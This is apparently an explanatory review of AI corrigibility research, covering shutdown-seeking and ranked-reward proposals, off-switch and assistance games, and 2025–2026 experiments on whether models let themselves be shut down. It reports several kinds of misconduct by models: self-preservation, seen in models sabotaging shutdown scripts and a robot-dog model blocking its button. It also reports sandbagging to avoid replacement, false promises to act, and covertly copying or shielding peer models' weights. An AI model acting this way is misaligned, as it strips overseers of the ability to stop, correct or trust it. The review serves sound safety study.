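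The definition still permits other kinds of manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, since a vigilant person would let it continue if the benefits outweighed the harm. The definition is also very demanding, because it requires vigilance to be certain. Carey and Everitt offer an algorithm that guarantees all three conditions by having the agent pursue its task only in ways that satisfy them. But the algorithm needs an accurate account of what people value to determine when someone ought to ask for a shutdown. They admit that designers who had such an account could simply tell the agent to act on it, and that corrigibility was supposed to protect people when the account was wrong.

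### Making shutdown the goal

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) drop the third demand and propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would put obstacles between the AI and shutdown, and remove them once it had done some useful work. It would pay invoices, for example, in order to be shut down.

Some researchers propose giving an AI the goal of shutting itself down, and they see three advantages. First, shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing, and developers could train for it by rewarding an agent each time it presses a shutdown button. Second, the goal has a natural end. An AI that has to make a thousand paperclips can never be certain that it has succeeded, so it might keep using resources to check, whereas an AI that has shut down does nothing more. Third, the goal can act as a tripwire. If developers worry that an AI will learn to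 hack, they can lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens only to someone who breaks a code. An AI that learns to hack will then use the skill to reach the button and turn itself off.

The main objection, which Soares and colleagues had raised nine years earlier, is that such an AI would manipulate or frighten people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this would be a safe way to fail. If an AI that is supposed to draw cute animals starts producing disturbing pictures so that someone will turn it off, its developers turn it off and design better obstacles for the next version. Developers could also discourage misbehaviour by responding with a slow shutdown, which leaves the AI with too little computing power to do anything but wait.

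This reply is convincing when the misbehaviour is a disturbing picture. It is much weaker for an agent that controls a company's bank account, because the quickest way to get someone to press the button might be to send all the money to strangers, and the money would be gone by the time the AI was off. Goldstein and Robinson suggest using such AIs mainly to test a development process, and giving other goals to the systems that people eventually deploy. That reduces the danger but leaves the deployed systems without a tripwire.

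A shutdown-seeking AI is also not fully corrigible. It might resist an attempt to change its goal, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down. If its goal were only a temporary shutdown, it might first set up defences to keep people from disabling it permanently while it was off.

### Ranked goals and a single goal

Some newer proposals keep the agent's ordinary task but rank it below safety. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, which contains the proof that no single reward function meets all the criteria, proposes five reward functions in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Weights enforce the ranking. For example, the task might be worth between −10 and 10, with weights of 110 for deference, 60 for truthfulness, 50 for avoiding irreversible effects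 and 1 for the task. If the agent acts without waiting for a person's decision, its deference score falls from +1 to −1, which lowers its total score by 220 points. It could gain at most 120 points from truthfulness, 50 from irreversible effects and 20 from the task, a total of 190, so it waits.

The proof covers a version of the off-switch game, a model in which an agent can act, switch itself off or wait for a human's decision. A further theorem extends the guarantee to many steps and to agents that create other agents. If the agent has learned its five rewards only approximately, the chance of a violation stays within a limit that shrinks as the error does. In the single-step game, however, the best policy is always to wait for a person, so the design relies on the kind of prior approval that people tend to give without checking. An agent that meets the shutdown criteria can also still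 do harm on balance if the person overseeing it makes poor decisions.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for both incomplete preferences, as Thornley does, and a ranking in which no amount of a lower good can make up for the loss of a higher one. A ranking that uses finite weights holds only if the value of the task has an upper limit. Under the weights above, an invoice agent that came to value a single payment at 1,000 would no longer wait.

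In the essay series *Corrigibility as Singular Target* (2024), Max Harms proposes training an AI to care only about being corrigible, without the ordinary task as a second goal. An agent with a second goal always has some reason to trade its corrigibility against that goal. Harms's AI would still do useful work because the people in charge ask for it. He also hopes that an AI that was only roughly corrigible would help people find and fix its remaining faults. That hope is reasonable if the faults are mistakes the AI would want people to correct, but a fault in its idea of correction could survive, because the AI would use that same idea to look for faults.

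### From a specified preference to a trained one

All these proposals specify which preferences or behaviour an agent should have. Developers of current systems can't write a preference into a neural network the way Holtman wrote one into his simulator. They reward behaviour and hope that it comes from the preference they intended.

Thornley explains why training an agent not to interfere with shutdown gives little assurance that it never will. Suppose developers put an agent in an environment where it can block a person's path to the shutdown button, and they reward it for staying out of the way. After enough training, it always does. It might have learned never to interfere with shutdown, or only not to block that path. If it learned only the latter, it could still hide behaviour that people would want to stop, talk them out of pressing the button, build a decoy button or get another agent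 to interfere. Developers can train against each of these, but the agent may learn to avoid only those particular tricks. Even a general aversion to interfering might be too weak if the agent later found an opportunity far more valuable than anything it met in training.

Goldstein and Robinson face the same difficulty in reverse. If developers reward an AI for pressing a shutdown button, it may come to value pressing the button rather than the shutdown that follows. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button so it could keep pressing it.

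Thorstad is more optimistic because current models do generalise from their training, and he agrees that developers should include plenty of shutdown requests in it. He also thinks an AI that sometimes disobeys is very different from one that ignores an urgent warning of catastrophe, just as a disobedient dog is still very unlikely to eat its owner. This is a fair reply to the claim that resistance is inevitable, but it doesn't show the clerk how to find out which preference her invoice agent has learned.

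The experiments by Cullen and colleagues show that training can make an agent follow a specified pattern of choices in a small world, where researchers can list every possible run length and count how often the agent picks each one. An agent with an email account, a bank connection and the ability to write programs has more ways to keep itself running than anyone can list, and its developers can test only the ones they have thought of.

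## Would an AI unsure of what people want let them stop it?

Another approach, proposed by Stuart Russell and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, is to build machines that try to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing exactly what those preferences are. If the person reaches for the off switch, the machine learns that it was probably about to do something she doesn't want, so it has a reason of its own to let her turn it off.

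An assistance game is a formal model in which a human and a machine share one utility function, but only the human knows what it is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* lists principles under which the machine's sole objective is to satisfy human preferences, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Uncertainty has no effect by itself. An agent that is unsure of its reward and can never learn more about it behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average of the possible rewards. For uncertainty to matter, the human's decision has to give the agent information about its reward.

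### Three moves

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to a single choice. A robot has an action in mind that is worth *U* to the human, though the robot doesn't know *U*. It can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Being off is worth 0. A rational human, in this model, allows the action exactly when *U* is not negative, so the expected values are:

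- Acting: E[*U*]
- Switching off: 0
- Deferring: E[max(*U*, 0)]

The larger of *U* and 0 is always at least as big as either one. Its average is therefore at least as big as both the value of acting and the value of switching off, so the robot never does worse on average by deferring. It does better whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose the invoice agent finds a late fee on a bill and is unsure whether the company would rather pay it to keep the supplier happy or contest it. Paying is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, so paying at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Asking the clerk first has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she blocks the payment when it would do harm.

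This works only because the clerk's decision depends on what the company wants. If lightning switched the agent off 40 per cent of the time, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the agent would do better to pay at once. The agent in the game also has a reason to keep its switch working. It expects 6 with a working switch and 2 without one, so it would give up to 4 to have a broken switch repaired. An agent built on utility indifference would give nothing.

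### When the clerk makes mistakes

Now suppose the clerk gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whichever answer is right. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*. This is better than acting if she is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time.

But after watching the company handle many late fees, the agent might be 95 per cent sure that paying is right. Acting is then worth 9.5 − 0.5 = 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so the agent will stop deferring if the error rate *e* is above 5 per cent.

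| Agent's confidence in paying | Acting | Deferring | Deference ends when *e* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | 40% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 − 10*e* | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*e* | 1% |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the agent defers only while the clerk is less likely to be wrong than it is. It therefore defers less as it learns, even if the clerk is no less careful. The agent keeps deferring for longer if the possible loss is larger than the possible gain. If a wrong payment lost 100 instead of 10, an agent that was 95 per cent confident would defer to her as long as her error rate was below about 34 per cent.

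Sometimes people want an agent to stop deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. They also worked out the general trade-off for a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring, compared with its best alternative, is

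Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*).

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot gains more from deferring when it is less certain about *U* and when her decisions depend more strongly on *U*. It gains less when it expects the action to be very good or very bad and she often overrules it.

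*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) criticised these assumptions about the robot's belief and the human's errors as unrealistic, and replaced them with a full game-theoretic analysis. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) presents a later version of the game, in which the robot must also be uncertain to leave its switch alone if the human isn't fully rational.

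Designers could keep an agent artificially unsure, but that would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces its value more when it has more actions to choose from. Nalisnick points out in a set of lecture slides, *The Off-Switch Problem*, that in the extreme case, an agent that always sees some chance of harm always asks, so it automates nothing.

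Asking also takes people's time. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the original form of the assistance game. It shows that the agent can resist correction after small changes to three assumptions: that the game happens once, that the human is rational and that giving feedback takes her no time or effort. In the late-fee example, an agent that is 95 per cent confident gains only 0.5 by asking even a perfect clerk. If the time she spends answering is worth more than 0.5, the agent pays without asking.

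### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that an AI can have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational human even when both want the same thing.

In their main example, a woman wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI gets deletion code that suits one of the two versions, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

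| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, a woman with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code would lose her 1 on average, and a woman with version 2.0 should agree. The average over the four cases is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which yields (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75. Old code is fairly safe on either version, and the woman knows that any code she is asked about is new.

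The AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks when the human can see only the first digit of her version number. When she can see the whole number, the AI's best plan is to run one of the two kinds of code without asking.

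Letting the AI explain itself doesn't reliably help either. If it can pass on everything it has seen, it can always defer to the human. But if it can send only a limited set of messages, adding one more can make an AI that always asked almost never ask. Garber and colleagues also considered a human who ignores what she could infer from being asked. Giving this human more information can make the outcome worse, which could give the AI an incentive to keep her less informed.

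These plans get the best result for the human under the model's payoffs. But Garber and colleagues say those payoffs may not capture everything she cares about, in which case an AI that skips her approval to maximise them is a concern. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice. In the file example, an agent with the ranked rewards from *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* would always wait, and so would average 1 instead of 1.75.

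### Listening without obeying

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared an AI deferring to humans with a result the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, that under certain conditions an agent can't expect to do worse by learning something before it decides. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that real AI agents may not meet those conditions, and that meeting them wouldn't guarantee that the agents defer.

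Good's agent maximises expected utility, gets its information for free and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that pays special attention to the worst case may turn down free information because it might be misled. An agent that isn't sure it will update correctly may also turn it down. Neth thinks advanced agents should have some doubt about their own updating, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general and any physical system can malfunction.

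His other objection uses an example adapted from Russell's *Human Compatible*, in which an AI assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer is always accurate, asking her first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because she would approve the booking 90 per cent of the time and it would then be worth 45 on average. But Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. If the answer Rob hears is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob does better to book without asking when ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent.

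At an error rate of 2 per cent, Rob still loses nothing by hearing Alice's answer if it can book anyway, but it would book whatever she said. An AI can therefore value information about people's wishes without obeying them, and Good's theorem supports only valuing the information.

One reply is that Rob is right to book, and Neth accepts this if Rob's prior, its starting beliefs about what Alice wants, is reasonable. But the appeal of the off-switch game was that designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly in advance. If deference depends on the prior, they have to get the prior right instead, and Neth sees no reason to expect that to be easier. He applies this to Russell's example of a plan that would stop climate change but permanently turn the sky orange. An AI that was confident enough in the plan, and doubtful enough of people's answers, would carry it out without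 asking.

Neth shows that deference isn't guaranteed, which matters if one failure could be irreversible. His numbers are weaker evidence of how often deference would fail. Rob stops asking partly because the worst booking loses only 10. An agent that gave even a small probability to a catastrophe would have much more reason to ask, so the greater danger is an agent that doesn't consider a catastrophe possible.

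### A mistake in the agent's model

Carey studied that danger in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). In his example, a safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on what the human wants. In one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error that makes the agent count the loss of 50 as a gain of 54.

The faulty agent is still uncertain about what the human wants, but it thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing she says can change its choice. The agent causes the loss of 50 in 5 per cent of all cases, which subtracts 2.5 from the average result. The most anyone can gain in the game is 2, so the human loses on average whatever she does. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty agent ignores it for the same reason.

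The result changes if programmers force the agent to obey the shutdown command. The human then orders the safe action and shuts the agent down if it disobeys, for an average payoff of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the faulty agent can find a way to avoid the button, it does so, and the losses return.

Carey concludes that the theorems about deference are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that overrides the rest of the system even when it has serious errors. The agent should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks this design is feasible but does not supply one.

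The framework itself may also be mistaken. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that an agent in an assistance game assumes people have a utility function and is unsure only which one. Real people change their minds and want conflicting things. If the clerk stops a payment because she is torn about the supplier, the agent has to treat her hesitation as evidence of a settled ranking that she doesn't have.

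### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that in their game the off switch is the only source of information about what the human wants. If there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide. Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, developed this into an objection they call the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the objection and includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell.

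In the post's example, an AI thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer reaches for the off switch, which suggests that blue was wrong. Suppose that fulfilling people's real wish is worth 100, fulfilling a wrong one is worth 0, and people would achieve 60 by themselves. If the AI guesses between red paperclips and yellow staples, it expects 50, so it would prefer to be switched off and get 60. But it could also refuse to be switched off, find out whether people want red paperclips or yellow staples, and get 100.

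If people do want one of the three, this may not be a bad outcome for them. But if they want none of them, the AI learns everything it can, settles on the best of its wrong theories, and no longer has any doubt that would give it a reason to let people stop it. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to protect itself from the start. That reason is weaker if the AI expects people to repair and restart it, since a shutdown would then be only a delay. It disappears only if the AI believes the repaired version would do better than it would by staying on.

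Russell replies that the AI in the example becomes certain of something false only because its designers gave it a prior that assigns zero probability to what people actually want. An AI that started with a broad range of possibilities would narrow them gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission in the meantime. Russell adds that "keep observing" is itself an action in the off-switch game, so the AI would propose it to the human unless it already knew her answer. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he sees no problem with letting it continue. He also doesn't think the AI's final understanding has to be perfect. If people got 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than through their own efforts.

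Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops investigating when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. It then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. He believes any learning rule people can currently write would leave that average far from human values. He agrees with Russell that a rule for learning preferences is probably much simpler to write than the preferences themselves. But he argues that nobody would need to stop an AI whose rule was perfect, and that an AI wouldn't let anyone fix a flaw in its rule.

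The post concludes that the dispute depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Carey's sign error is a simple example of this. Russell's argument works for the invoice agent's ordinary doubts, such as whether to contest a late fee, because the right answer is among the possibilities the agent considers. But people also want an off switch in case the designers have made a mistake. Yudkowsky has the better argument there, because the mistake may be in the part of the agent that is supposed to make it defer.

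### Putting uncertainty into a trained system

Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone knows how to build such an agent with deep learning, the training of large neural networks, because developers can't write a goal directly into a network. Russell replies that this problem applies only to systems that rely on deep learning alone. The game-playing program AlphaZero, for example, combines a neural network with a search procedure that people wrote.

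*AssistanceZero* (2025) takes the combined approach. Its neural network predicts both the reward and what the human will do next, and a search procedure uses those predictions to plan under uncertainty. Assistance games have been hard to scale up partly because planning over many possible goals is generally considered computationally intractable. The agent also needs a realistic model of how people respond to it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what an agent can infer from a human's action depends on her whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. If the clerk approves every payment, the agent learns nothing from her approval.

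Many language models learn instead through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward responses that people rate highly. *AssistanceZero* points out that this method doesn't encourage a model to stay uncertain about a user's goals, and that rewarding single responses discourages it from asking clarifying questions. The off-switch theorem therefore doesn't predict how such a model will react to a shutdown command. If the model complies, it may be because people rated obedient answers highly, whether or not it is unsure what they want.

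## Do current AI models allow themselves to be shut down?

Researchers can't tell from a language model's training how it will respond to a stop order, so they give models tasks, tell them to stop and record what they do. By late 2026, the leading models almost always stopped when the order was clear and they could check who had sent it. They stopped much less reliably when they couldn't check the sender or when people let them decide whether to stop.

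### Maths problems and a shutdown warning

The best-known tests come from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. A model gets a short series of maths problems and a command that fetches the next one. Partway through, the model learns from a message that using the command again will shut down its machine. The model can use the command anyway and leave its work unfinished, or it can interfere with the shutdown and keep going.

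In its first test, in 2025, Palisade ran each model 100 times with an instruction to allow the shutdown. According to Xataka On's *OpenAI Just Demonstrated That AI Systems No Longer Obey Unconditionally*, OpenAI's Codex-mini interfered with the shutdown in 12 runs and its o3 in 7, while every Claude, Gemini and Grok model in the test complied. When Palisade removed the instruction, o3 interfered in 79 runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 3.

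*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) extended the test to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. According to Thorstad's summary, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time when given no instruction about shutdown. A request in the user's message to allow the shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when the message added that the request applied even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the message gave shutdown priority over all other instructions.

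Models can also receive a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company running the model that comes before anything a user types. A company would naturally put a rule about shutdown there, but Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction in the system prompt than in the user's message. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97 per cent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. That figure probably comes from the system-prompt trials, because it is well above Thorstad's figures for instructions in the user's message. The same difference may explain why *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) gives a rate of about 90 per cent for Grok 4 even after Palisade strengthened its wording.

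Palisade Research's *Technical Report* describes a similar conflict, set up in February 2026, in which a language model steered a robot dog on patrol around a room with a large red shutdown button. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. This happened in 3 of 10 trials with the real dog and in 52 of 100 simulated ones. Ten trials are too few to show whether the two settings differ, since 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made the behaviour rarer in simulation but did not end it. The trial shows that a model can resist a shutdown it sees a person trigger through a camera, but the dog also had an unfinished job, so the trial does not show why the model resisted.

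### Confusion, the task or a preference for running

A model might interfere with shutdown because it is trying to finish its task, has misunderstood what people want, or prefers to keep running. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tried to distinguish these reasons by running a test similar to Palisade's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times per condition. It counted the model as complying only if the model requested the next problem immediately after the warning. Palisade counted only successful interference as a failure, so a model that looked around before complying would fail Google DeepMind's test and pass Palisade's.

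| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Advance request to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The last condition is the best evidence that the unfinished task was responsible. It used the original, unclear instructions, but the model had nothing left to finish and always complied. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run of the last three conditions.

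Confusion also contributed to the failures to comply. When Gemini failed to comply in the second condition, its written reasoning mentioned completing the task or saving its progress. Sometimes the model produced no command because it misunderstood this as the way to accept a shutdown, so the clearer instructions also explained how to comply.

The replacement condition shows only that any preference the model had for running was weaker than a clear instruction. The researchers told the model that they would wipe it, but they kept the instruction that shutdown came first. Google DeepMind accepts that a mild preference may exist. Palisade found that models resisted more when told they would never run again, though *SurvAIval* describes the increase as modest and limited to models that already resisted. The increase may not reflect a preference for running, because a model that will never run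 again also can't finish its task later.

Palisade's follow-up also used clearer instructions, and resistance fell but did not disappear. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own version of the test and confirmed that it worked less well than DeepMind's wording. The two groups partly agree about the cause. As ScienceAlert reports, Palisade's researchers also think a drive to complete the task is a more likely explanation than a will to survive, but that is still a problem if the drive overrides an instruction to allow shutdown.

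An independent replication supports both sets of results. A participant in a one-week project programme at BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, ran Palisade's code on o4-mini 100 times. The model interfered in about 15 per cent of runs, compared with Palisade's 23.4 per cent, a difference that could be due to the smaller sample. With Google DeepMind's wording, it never interfered. Zero cases in 100 runs is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

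A commenter on Google DeepMind's post disputed that ambiguity was the cause. The commenter argued that the model had worked out that it couldn't finish its task if it was shut down, as theorists had predicted, and that a clear instruction merely outweighed this reasoning. People can give such an instruction about shutdown, but they can't list every other unwanted act that might help with a task. One of the researchers replied that protecting one particular task is different from having learned in training to protect oneself in general, and that the test gives no evidence of general self-protection. The commenter saw no real difference, because a model that reasons this way about one task could do so about many.

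The experiments fit both descriptions. For practical control, the important result is that a stop worked reliably only when the instructions had already given it priority. One of the main reasons to interrupt an agent is that people make mistakes in its instructions, and they might also make a mistake in the instruction about stopping.

### Stop orders during ordinary work

Thorstad adds that Schlatter and colleagues studied only one task, that nothing harmful was at stake, and that one of the thirteen models caused most of the trouble. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks by inserting stop orders into recordings of agents at work. They used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems; 50 from Terminal-Bench 2, which involves command-line work; and 50 sessions with real developers from the SWE-chat collection. They interrupted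 each recording at ten points with each of six messages and gave the results to seven models, for a total of 63,000 tests.

The shutdown messages included a plain order to stop, a report of an emergency elsewhere in the company and a notice that the task was cancelled. An agent could stop, postpone the shutdown or refuse. It could also first check a digital signature to verify that the order came from its trusted operator. The models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat.

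In an earlier, smaller set of runs, the order was plain text with no signature. In a few further runs, the researchers hid an order in a file or database result that the agent read while working. An agent should ignore such an order because anyone could have put it there. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Obeyed a planted order |
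|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When orders carried no signature, Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the genuine ones, but also nearly all the planted ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all the genuine orders and most of the planted ones. A model that can't check where an order comes from risks either ignoring genuine orders or obeying planted ones, so a low failure rate on genuine orders may only mean that strangers can stop the agent too.

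On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of failures to stop came after the agent had verified the order's signature, so doubt about the sender doesn't explain every failure. Some agents probably meant to obey, since almost a fifth of the SWE-chat failures came from agents that agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing. Others said that the task came first. One Kimi model confirmed that an order was genuine and then put off stopping because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it. Another was told that it had used 95 per cent of its budget and must stop at once, and it treated this as a reason to hurry.

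Having an unfinished task mattered here too. A notice that the task was cancelled led to the fewest failures in all three collections, perhaps because it left the agent with nothing to complete. On SWE-bench, the failure rate rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of a recording to 1.2 per cent near the end. A programming agent gets credit only for work it submits, so it can still lose almost all of that credit just before submission, although the earlier argument about short tasks might suggest that an agent with few steps left has less to lose.

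On the two benchmarks, most agents that failed to stop kept issuing commands without explicitly refusing. A monitor that checked only for explicit refusals would therefore miss most of the failures.

Biyani and colleagues recorded how an agent responded to a single order and blocked any commands it issued. Their agents had no shutdown mechanism to interfere with, and an agent that persuaded its operator never to send the order would have received a perfect score.

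### When people leave the decision to the agent

*SurvAIval* tested 15 models in scenarios where a simulated person raises a problem and the agent discovers that solving it properly would get the agent shut down, replaced, restricted or retrained. The person then leaves the decision to the agent and stays silent. In one scenario, an agent in a hospital pharmacy has to report a safety incident that involves its own dose checks.

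In 26.4 per cent of 6,944 runs, the agent acted to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome the person needed. The outcome never happened in 70 per cent of those cases, or about 18 per cent of all runs. The rates ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored at most 1.1 per cent of signed orders in the tests by Biyani and colleagues. The two studies therefore measure different things. A model can reliably obey stop orders and still often protect its own position when nobody gives one. People who rely on an agent to report its own faults need to know about this self-protection, because they may learn from its reports that they should stop it.

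Part of the *SurvAIval* total is open to dispute. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61 per cent, but in 43 per cent of its cases it handed the decision back to the person. *SurvAIval* counts this as delay because the person had already delegated the decision. In the off-switch game, however, people often want an agent to hand a decision back to a human.

The scenarios also provide better evidence about motives than the maths test, because some come in pairs that differ only in who bears the loss. Agents taking a short knowledge test deliberately gave wrong answers in 24 per cent of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, but in only 5 per cent when the score had no such consequence. Confusion or an unfinished task does not easily explain this difference. Other results suggest concern for people. Agents told to uninstall themselves and delete their memory resisted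 in 10 per cent of runs, but in 54 per cent when the memory held a free clinic's only copy of its notes, which many human employees would also object to deleting.

Agents cited their own fate as the reason in 37 per cent of cases where they acted to protect themselves, the task in 30 per cent and other people in 19 per cent. These explanations don't prove a motive, but they changed with the circumstances. When agents faced permanent deletion, they acted to protect themselves and cited their own fate in 10 per cent of all runs. When they faced restriction instead, that share fell to 3 per cent, while the share in which they acted to protect themselves and cited the task stayed at 12 per cent.

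Whether the step happened by default also made a difference. When the agent had to carry out the step itself, it blocked the outcome in 82 per cent of self-preservation cases, mostly by putting the step off and never taking it. When the step would happen unless it intervened, the agent blocked the outcome in fewer than half of cases. A company can therefore schedule the shutdown itself instead of asking the agent to perform it. It should also check records of the agent's actions, because in 35 per cent of the self-preservation cases the agent promised to take the step but never did.

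### Whether the old rates still hold

The rates of 88 to 95 per cent for o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 are poor guides to current models. Grok 4.6 ignored at most 0.4 per cent of signed orders in any of the three collections, and GPT-5.6-Sol at most 0.3 per cent. However, neither result comes from Palisade's maths test, in which a model must let a shutdown run on its own machine. Agents in the three collections could check an order and had no shutdown mechanism within reach, so the improvement may be partly due to the easier situation.

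Some of these results also predate the most recent models. Gemini 4 Argon's 4 per cent in *SurvAIval* is a large improvement on Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same scenarios. Biyani and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, not their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. It is reasonable to expect the successors to behave similarly, but models from the same developer can differ greatly. In *SurvAIval*, Claude Haiku 5.5 had one of the highest rates and Claude Opus 5.5 one of the lowest.

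Developers' general risk ratings don't show how likely a model is to ignore a stop order, because they combine many kinds of behaviour with the safeguards around the model. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" when it released Fable 5.1, citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk remains low for the next version.

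### Models that protect other models

In theory, an agent has an incentive to avoid its own shutdown. In spring 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported that models would also act to keep other models running. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes the experiments. A model had to assess another model's work or manage the server that held the other model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The instructions did not include preventing the shutdown.

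All seven models in the study acted to protect peer AI models at significant rates. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer it had worked well with in 99.7 per cent of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro moved a peer's weights to another server in up to 97 per cent. Models also protected peers they had clashed with, though less often. Most models acted covertly, but Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task and called the shutdown unethical.

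Some models also treated their own shutdown differently when a peer was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1 per cent of trials when alone and in 31 per cent with a peer. A model that accepts shutdown when researchers test it alone may therefore behave differently in a company that runs several agents together.

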